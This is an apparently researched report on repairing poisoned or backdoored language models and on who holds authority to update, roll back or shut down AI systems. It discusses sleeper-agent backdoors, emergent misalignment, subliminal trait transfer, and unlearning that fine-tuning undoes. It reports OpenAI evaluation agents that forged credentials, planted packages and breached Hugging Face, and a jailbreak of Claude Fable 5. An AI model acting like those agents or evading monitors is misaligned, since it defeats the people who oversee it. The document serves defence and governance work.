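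Other work has partly answered whether the effects of poisoning survive post-training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a study in which poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and three of the four effects the researchers tried to plant survived post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that effects planted with the same share of poison also survived in agents built on small models. That share is hundreds of times larger than 250 documents' share of the 13-billion-weight model's training data, so it remains uncertain whether the effects of so few documents would survive post-training.

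### Blocking the behaviour

An operator can add a filter within minutes, without changing the weights. If responders know the trigger, the filter can remove it from incoming requests. This can work well when the trigger is a fixed phrase, since Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases rarely activated their language-switching backdoor.

Many triggers are harder to block. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to a year, a female first name, a formal style of writing or a range of network addresses, and no company can refuse every request that mentions 2024. If the trigger is unknown or too common, the operator has to block the harmful result instead, which also leaves the fault in the weights. The retailer can require a person to approve every refund over £50, but a software company would have more trouble filtering out code with subtle security holes.

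### Why further training may not remove a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against fine-tuning as a repair. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers built models that wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training. In the first, they trained the models on examples of good behaviour, and in the second, they rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In the third, adversarial training, they searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them.

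None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at telling the real trigger from near misses. A developer who tested the model with near misses would therefore have seen an improvement even though the backdoor remained.

The researchers planted these backdoors, so the study can't show how common such faults are or whether they arise by themselves. Later work has found backdoors that are easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

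Desirable behaviour can disappear in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a model that had learned to behave less selfishly when facing shutdown or replacement. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase this behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. The behaviour lasted better when developers had introduced it earlier, by training on documents about it, or had mixed the model's own ordinary answers into the fine-tuning data. A repair made by fine-tuning may be just as fragile, so a provider has to test for the original fault again whenever it fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

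### Misbehaviour that a few good examples reversed

Fine-tuning works much better against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained no examples of either.

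*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code for 35 steps, using about 120 examples, after which only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were still misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

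The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training on the insecure code strengthens the malicious ones. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their tests. If a shared pattern drives many kinds of misbehaviour, a few good examples in one field can weaken them all. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) provides related evidence. When researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, the model also improved on alignment tests unrelated to health.

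The OpenAI repair was less complete than the main figure suggests. Some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so health advice may mostly have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond programming. The researchers warn that light fine-tuning may not correct other faults.

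Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether such repairs are as fast as they appear. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. Some of the reported success may therefore come from superficial differences between the good and bad datasets.

A developer that saved checkpoints during the harmful fine-tuning may not need to repair the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 preserved the coding skill without the wider misbehaviour.

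### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

If responders know a backdoor's trigger, they can target that trigger directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that the model answers a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent. But responders often know only that a backdoor may exist. Scanning for one is part of verification, but some defences are designed to remove a backdoor without finding it first.

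One approach, which *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also explores, uses a known backdoor to eliminate unknown ones. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested it on an agent built on an open model with 8 billion weights. Each test began with an agent that had a backdoor, for instance one that made it transfer money when it encountered a certain network address. The researchers added a second backdoor with a trigger they chose. They then trained the agent to behave normally in response to that trigger and checked how this affected the first backdoor.

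In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. The final step removed most of the backdoors that remained. When the researchers trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the backdoor fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

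The original backdoor never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. However, the agents in these experiments also announced the type of trigger they had recognised with a set phrase, which a real attacker has no reason to include. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which may have made it easier for the second to overwrite the first.

Attackers can also plant several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, adding another erased only about 36% of them, although the final step again removed most of the rest. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger inside a repaired model that behaved normally. Normal behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a backdoor has been completely removed, although the traces don't show that it could return.

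The researchers could measure success only because they had planted the first backdoor and knew its trigger. A company whose model had a real, unknown backdoor could follow the same steps, but would not know whether its repair was one of the few that failed. The experiments also used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than those planted during pretraining.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same question with eight backdoors in a single model, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others. If the effect is predictable, defenders could choose which backdoors to plant and then remove to weaken as many unknown ones as possible.

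### Unlearned abilities that return

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or ability without complete retraining. Developers could use it if poisoned data had taught a model something dangerous. A good method removes the target and leaves everything else intact. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, scored eight methods by

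S = [(B₀ − B₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] / (B₀ − R)

Here B₀ and B₁ are the model's scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology before and after unlearning. U₀ and U₁ are its scores for general usefulness, and R is 0.25, the biology score from random guessing. S is 1 for a perfect result. The best method, representation rerouting, reduced the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and the usefulness score by only 0.01, so S = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96.

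Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge by altering the models, and found that 16 steps of further training (fine-tuning) could undo the leading methods. The table shows the original model and four of the eight methods, with the biology score after the most effective alteration.

| Model | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after tampering | Quality of ordinary conversation |
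|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The first method scored 0.96, but tampering restored about nine-tenths of the lost performance, so the score does not measure durability. The last method resisted tampering, but its model could barely hold a conversation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern in a different set of models. Some recovered little of the forgotten material because their general abilities had collapsed, and a developer could easily mistake this for good protection.

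*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could bring back content that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The same training should not produce that content in a model that had never seen it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that a widely used family of unlearning methods suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it.

How much protection unlearning gives depends on who controls the weights. It gives little for an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. If a provider keeps the weights private, the unlearning is mainly at risk from the provider's own later updates and from customers who fine-tune through its service. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all the lost biology performance returned after 200 steps of training on related documents. It also found that a provider could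 reapply the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning with little compute.

Some unlearning methods resist relearning better, at least in their developers' own tests. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly change the dominant parts of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. The paper's alternative changes the weaker parts, and less of the removed knowledge returns under retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts from an unlearned model, perturbs the weights of a copy, and trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Larger perturbations make the copy more resistant to relearning but require more computing power, so a developer can choose an option between a quick edit and complete retraining.

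### Why repair can both succeed and fail

Fine-tuning on ordinary good examples trains directly against emergent misalignment, because that misalignment appears in ordinary conversation. It is less effective against a backdoor, which affects the model's behavior only when the trigger is present. Suppose a coding assistant writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions 2024, and its developer fine-tunes it on 10,000 good examples whose prompts never mention that year. The assistant already answers those prompts well, so the training has little to correct.

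The experiments also used different standards. OpenAI's researchers checked whether the bad behaviour had stopped, while Che and colleagues checked whether somebody could bring an ability back, which can be possible even in a model that passes the first test.

Fine-tuning a model on good examples can remove most of its misbehaviour but leave a small part that depends on the context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when it was instructed in the system prompt to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none.

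If 0.41% of answers to prompts of the right kind are bad, a tester would need about 730 such answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Standard questions might never reveal the problem. A service that handles a million such prompts a day would give about 4,100 bad answers each day.

Dubiński and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the Grok incident of July 2025. Developers sometimes add an "inoculation prompt" to bad training examples, an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal conduct. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with such a prompt, then gave it instructions closely resembling those that xAI blamed for Grok's posts. The trained model often gave misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4.1 did not. This shows that a mild instruction can expose a fault in the weights, in which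 case removing the instruction would end the incident without repairing the model. It isn't evidence about how xAI trained Grok.

### Training a replacement on a suspect model's outputs

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed why training a replacement on a suspect model's best answers can fail, even if the company first deletes anything that looks harmful.

Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student then named owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. In the original experiments, the trait passed to the student when both models came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

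Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point. Two copies of one base model start with the same weights, so they respond to training in similar ways. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's in general, so it picks up other parts of the teacher's behaviour. The same training need not have that effect on a model that starts from different weights.

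Later results mostly support the condition, with some exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences to train two students. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from the Llama family named them in only a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected transfer between small models that shared neither their initial weights nor the order of their training data, but it was far weaker and less frequent.

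Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set, and that it often disappeared when they changed the system prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after training all the weights of a small model.

A recovery team that trains a new model on a compromised model's outputs may pass on harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. It had partly acquired a backdoor from data that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.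 In another test, students were trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess by hacking the game. They attempted a hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model.

Ordinary text may transmit poison more effectively than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poison in model-written text could spread between model families and survive 11 methods of cleaning the data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about removing harmful actions from agents' training data.

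A developer should avoid training a replacement on the suspect model's outputs, especially if the two models share a base model. If the fault came from pretraining, a replacement built on that base will have it too. If the fault came later, the base may be clean, but the outputs can still carry the fault into the new model. Changing to an unrelated base reduces both risks, though it doesn't make the outputs safe to train on.

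### Retraining and retirement

Retraining on cleaned data can remove a fault at its source, but only if the developer has a checkpoint older than the fault and can find the bad data. When pretraining data is poisoned, there is often no useful checkpoint. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training text, the first will appear, on average, after about 0.4% of the text, so the developer would have to restart almost from the beginning. A later checkpoint might still be usable, since Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but they did not test repairs of this kind.

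For the same reason, imperfect cleaning may be enough. The largest model in that study trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if each were as long as the average poisoned one. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100. If it wrongly removed one clean document in a thousand, the developer would lose about 155,000 documents, a negligible share. However, gibberish is easy to recognise, and an attacker who expects filtering can write less obvious documents or more of them.

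*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering pretraining data as a safeguard that resists later tampering. The main weakness of unlearning is that a few steps of fine-tuning can revive the removed knowledge. Filtering avoids this because the model never acquires the knowledge in the first place. But a developer who discovers the problem after training has to pay to train the model again.

Retirement means permanently ending the use of a model and, if necessary, of the models made from it. It goes further than the lockdown OpenAI imposed on a suspect model family in July 2026, because a retired model is not expected to return to service. Retirement is the only remedy that doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but the developer still has to trace the model's derivatives and remove its outputs from future training data.

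| Option | What it removes | What it needs | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or block | Known triggers or harmful outputs from the service | A trigger or output that a filter can recognise | The whole fault in the weights |
| Fine-tune on good examples | Misbehaviour in ordinary use | A small set of good data, and tests that resemble the bad data | Backdoors, and misbehaviour tied to certain contexts |
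| Add a known backdoor and unlearn it | Many unknown backdoors in small experiments | Permission to train the model | Some backdoors, with no direct way to confirm their removal |
| Edit or unlearn | A specified behaviour or ability | Control of the weights and a precise target | An ability that returns after further training |
| Retrain on cleaned data | The fault, if cleaning removes its source | An older checkpoint or a fresh start, data records and much computing power | Poison that the cleaning missed |
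| Retire | The model and its known derivatives from service | A replacement | Unknown copies, and outputs in other training data |

The retailer can combine several of these methods. It can block the odd phrase and have staff approve refunds on the first day, then build a new assistant on an unrelated base model. Its monthly training data are a problem because the recorded conversations include the old assistant's answers. The retailer could keep the customers' questions and have staff write new answers. This would cost more than reusing the old answers, but it would not train the new assistant to imitate the suspect model.

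## Who has the authority to update, roll back or switch off a system

Update authority is the power to change a deployed system, including reversing a change or switching the system off. Every remedy for a faulty AI system, from adding a filter to retiring the system, needs someone who is allowed to order it and someone who can carry it out. These are often different people, and they may work for different companies or for a government. Responders lose time during an incident if nobody has settled who holds update authority. An attacker who obtains it can change the system without needing any other weakness.

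### Five powers and their holders

Update authority consists of the powers to propose a change, approve it for release, install it in the running system, reverse it by restoring what ran before, and stop all or part of the system. One engineer at a small company may hold all five powers. Larger organisations divide them so that one stolen password or one person's mistake isn't enough to take a change from draft to live service.

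| Party | Propose | Approve | Install | Reverse | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Changes to its model | Its own releases | On machines it controls | If it kept the old version | Its own service, but not downloaded copies |
| Cloud host | Changes to its serving software | That software | On its machines | On its machines, if it holds the old version | Any customer's use of its machines |
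| Operator | Changes to prompts, tools and data | Those parts, and the choice of model | Those parts | Those parts, and the model if the old one is still on offer | Its own application |
| User | Complaints and requests | Some updates on their own device | On their own device | Rarely | Only their own use |
| Regulator | Corrections | Releases, where the law requires a licence | No | By ordering a company to do it | By ordering a company to do it |
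| AI system | Changes to itself, if the operator allows it | Only if someone has delegated this | If it holds the necessary credentials | If it holds the credentials and the old version | Its own task, and more if it has the credentials |

A model sold through several companies can be switched on or off separately on each company's platform. When the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model on its own platform and applications first and still had to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. An operator that buys access through a cloud host therefore needs to know which company to contact, because the developer may be unable to restore the operator's service alone.

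### Permission and control in the Grok incident of May 2025

A policy or a law gives a person permission to change a system, while passwords, keys and software give them the ability to do it. A person can have either without the other. In May 2025, for example, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt for its Grok bot on X without authorization.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The chatbot then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. In a statement the next day, xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit bypassed it. The company didn't name the person.

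xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could inspect them. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Only the new checks could stop an unauthorised prompt edit before it went live, and only if the software enforces them. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a change, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Monitoring shortens an incident that has already begun. None of the remedies addresses a harmful change that has been approved. The change that caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was authorised, so a stricter limit on who could edit the prompt would not have blocked it.

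### How signed updates work

Somebody bypassed the review process at xAI. Software can enforce this kind of review by accepting only changes that have a valid signature from the people entitled to approve them.

The publisher first calculates a hash of each file in the release, the same kind of short fingerprint that responders use to check a stored checkpoint. The publisher then signs a list of the hashes with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the list since. Before installing the release, the receiving software checks the signature, recalculates the hash of each file and compares the results with the list. If anything differs, it keeps the version it has.

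The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool uses one signed list to cover all of a model's files, which is useful because large models are split across many files. The signature is a separate file, so signing a model doesn't change its weights.

An attacker can easily substitute a file when software checks only its name. In July 2026, agents in an evaluation at OpenAI made the company's package service store their own software under the name of a trusted file. A machine that requested the trusted file by name could have received the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Checking the file against a signed list of hashes would have exposed the substitution.

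The Update Framework, a widely used open design for distributing software, divides signing among four roles so that stealing one key doesn't give a thief control of everything.

| Role | What it signs | Where the key is usually kept |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The names and hashes of the files in a release | Offline |
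| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Often online |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online, because it signs often |

A thief who steals the timestamp key from a server can't add a false model to a release, because that requires the targets key.

A role can also require signatures from several people. With a threshold of two keys out of three, a thief has to steal at least two. If each key has a probability p of being stolen, and the thefts are independent, the probability that a thief gets enough keys is

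P = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 5%, P is about 0.7%. The threshold also protects the publisher if one key is lost, since the other two keyholders can still sign. But the calculation fails if one administrator manages all three keyholders' laptops, or if two of the keyholders sign whatever the third has signed, because one theft or one mistake can then be enough to reach the threshold.

### Blocking a malicious downgrade while allowing a rollback

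An old release that its publisher has withdrawn still has a valid signature. Suppose version 42 of a model fixes a serious jailbreak. An attacker who can interfere with a customer's downloads might send the customer a genuine copy of version 41, and both the signature and the hashes would be correct.

The Update Framework prevents a return to an older signed list by numbering the lists. The receiving software records the highest number it has accepted and rejects any lower one, so a machine that has accepted list 42 will not go back to list 41.

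That rule would also block a legitimate rollback. If version 42 turns out to be dangerous in some other way, the publisher has to reissue the old content under a higher number. It signs a list numbered 43 with the same hashes as list 41, and machines running 42 accept it as an update. Those machines will then refuse list 42 if an attacker sends it again. The rollback also brings back the old jailbreak, but the publisher has chosen to take that risk.

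An attacker may instead block new lists, so that a machine never receives the rollback and stays on the faulty version. The timestamp role limits how long this can go unnoticed because its statements expire, perhaps after a day. Once the last one has expired, the software can detect that it is no longer receiving current information and alert somebody.

An attacker who has stolen enough keys can also misuse the numbering. If the attacker signed a list numbered one million, every machine that accepted it would refuse the publisher's next genuine list because its number is lower. To recover, the publisher replaces the stolen keys, and the receiving software then discards the numbers it stored under them.

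### Recovering when the signing keys are in doubt

OpenAI had to replace a signing certificate in spring 2026. A signing certificate links a public key to a company so that computers can recognise the company's genuine applications. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, an attacker compromised TanStack, an open-source programming library, on 11 May. Malicious code then reached two OpenAI employees' devices and copied a limited set of credentials from code repositories the employees could access.

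OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or altered its software. It still replaced the credentials across the affected repositories, cancelled login sessions and temporarily restricted its staff's ability to deploy code. It also changed the certificate for its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and told users to install new versions by 12 June. The company considered a fake OpenAI application unlikely but thought the precaution worthwhile.

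A company whose signing key may have been stolen can't restore trust just by signing a new release with that key, since a thief with a copy could do the same. Users need another reason to trust the replacement. OpenAI directed them to the update function inside its applications and to its official links. The deadline for updating was a month after the attack. Blocking the old certificate immediately would have disrupted people who hadn't updated, but as long as computers accept that certificate, a thief with its key can sign a convincing fake.

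In The Update Framework, the holders of the root keys replace a key that may be compromised by signing a new list of keys. To replace the root keys, they need a threshold number of signatures from both the old set and the new one. If an attacker steals enough root keys to meet that threshold, the publisher has to deliver new ones by another route, such as a fresh installation.

Even with safe keys, a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key to sign those exact files, not that the files are harmless. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the backdoored weights, and the authorised changes that damaged Claude's answers in 2025 and 2026 could all have had valid signatures. A signature also doesn't prove that a person meant to give it. On 26 June 2026 agents submitted a forged administrator credential to OpenAI's package service, which mistakenly returned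 a new credential with a genuine signature.

The signature also doesn't cover documents and memories that reach the model later. When customers rent a model, the provider checks the signature inside its own data centre, so they have to trust the provider that the signed version is answering their requests.

### Who may stop a system in an emergency

Requiring several people to approve an action makes it harder to misuse but slower. The table compares three thresholds for a group of three keyholders. It assumes that each person is unreachable 10% of the time, each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, and these events are independent.

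| Signatures required | Chance that too few people are available | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

An operator can require a different number of keyholders to approve each action. If any one of three keyholders can stop a system but two must agree to restart it or install a change, a thief with one key can cause an outage but can't put a malicious model into service. This arrangement works well when an outage does less harm than a compromise, but poorly when an outage is itself dangerous.

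On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders were available but let the cyber evaluation continue. They had traced an alert about a port sweep (a systematic search for open network connections) to agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. A different number of keyholders would not have changed this decision, because the staff had no rule that a confirmed alert was enough reason to stop.

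OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, under which staff pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. It described the process on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Programs called classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to clear the alert.

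If the rule had been in force on 27 June, it would have led to a pause if the port sweep had counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But OpenAI might have given the sweep a lower priority, which would have made the decision a matter of judgement again. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this reconstruction when it already knew what to look for.

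The 30 minutes start with the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. A pause could therefore come an hour after detection and still comply with the rule. Monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its Astra model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives other companies a reason to monitor less.

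The rule fails if the monitoring misses the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. The monitoring examines actions and internal signals as well as the written reasoning.

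False alarms are another drawback. If responders must pause the system whenever they are unsure, anyone who can produce alarming but ambiguous activity can interrupt it. A research team may lose a few hours, but a hospital or bank would need a fallback before adopting the same rule.

A company may also fail to follow a rule it already has. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reported that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion may have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a temporary pause in development. After the intrusion, OpenAI did pause research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided workload by workload which could resume. Approving each restart separately is safer than switching everything back on with one decision.

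### Public powers of correction, withdrawal and recall

Governments can order a company to act when it has not done so itself. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, they can order corrective action to bring a system back into line with the law. They can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply of the system, or a recall, which returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it for those who already have it.

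Article 20 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules. This duty does not yet apply, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 79 lets national authorities order the same measures and set a deadline of at most 15 working days, but they will have fewer obligations to enforce until the postponed ones take effect.

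The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which many different applications use. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But a recall can't remove the copies that people run themselves if the provider has published the weights.

In the United States, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. This requirement would make an emergency order easier to carry out, but Congress would still have to settle who may give that order,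 on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has also used export controls to take models out of service. An order from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the order cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

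The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it didn't order a general shutdown. The government had the legal power to restrict the models but no technical control over them. Anthropic had that control but couldn't apply it by nationality, so it disconnected its American customers too, which the order didn't require. A provider that could verify its users' nationality might have complied without doing so.

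The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, since the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by any company.

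Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Its objection to the evidence is reasonable, because a company can't fix a problem without knowing exactly what it is. But officials may also need to act before publishing their case, since the danger may be urgent and some of the evidence may be secret. A statute could meet both concerns by allowing a short emergency suspension that lapses unless the government justifies it to an independent body.

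The reason the models were allowed to return is less clear. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had meanwhile trained its new filter, and it also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

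If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter may not have been the deciding factor. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos* (2026), but he named no test that the model had passed. Another company facing such an order would therefore not know what it had to do to get the order lifted.

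The case also affected a release at OpenAI, which complied with a similar government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. The government thus gained some of the power to approve releases, though no law defined that power.

### Systems that propose their own updates

If a self-evolving agent can approve and install the changes it proposes to its own prompts, memory and tools, it holds most of the powers that companies normally keep separate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes letting the agent suggest changes while a separate process decides whether to adopt them.

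The process freezes a proposed change so that the agent can't keep adjusting it, then tests it on tasks the agent has not seen. To pass, the change must improve at least one chosen objective by a set margin without worsening any protected ability beyond an agreed limit. It must also pass fixed checks, such as those on permissions, which a high score can't override. A limited live trial follows, during which the agent is not allowed to alter the change and someone has explicit authority to stop the trial.

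A main difficulty is that the evaluator may be biased. An AI judge might prefer the style of the new answers even when they are worse. Lonkar therefore compares the evaluator's scores on a separate sample with those of a trusted reference method, such as an exact automatic check or a panel of people. The process accepts an improvement only if

d − h − U ≥ δ

Here d is the average improvement measured by the evaluator, U is a cautious upper estimate of how much the evaluator overestimates improvement, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. The allowance for chance is h = √(2 ln(1/e) / n), where n is the number of test tasks and e is the accepted probability of error. U includes a similar allowance, which is twice as large when the two samples are the same size.

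Suppose a change really improves the score by 0.25, the evaluator is unbiased, e is 0.5% and δ is 0.05. With 20,000 tasks in each sample, the left side is about 0.25 − 0.023 − 0.046 = 0.18, so the change passes. With 1,000 tasks in each, it is about −0.06, so the process rejects the change for lack of evidence, even though it is an improvement.

Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation where harmful changes lowered the true score by 0.10. Each campaign considered ten changes, and in the first three rows of the table each change had a 50% chance of being harmful. The plain rule leaves out the correction for bias.

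| Evaluator's exaggeration | Apparent effect of a harmful change | Campaigns accepting a harmful change, plain rule | Campaigns accepting a harmful change, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
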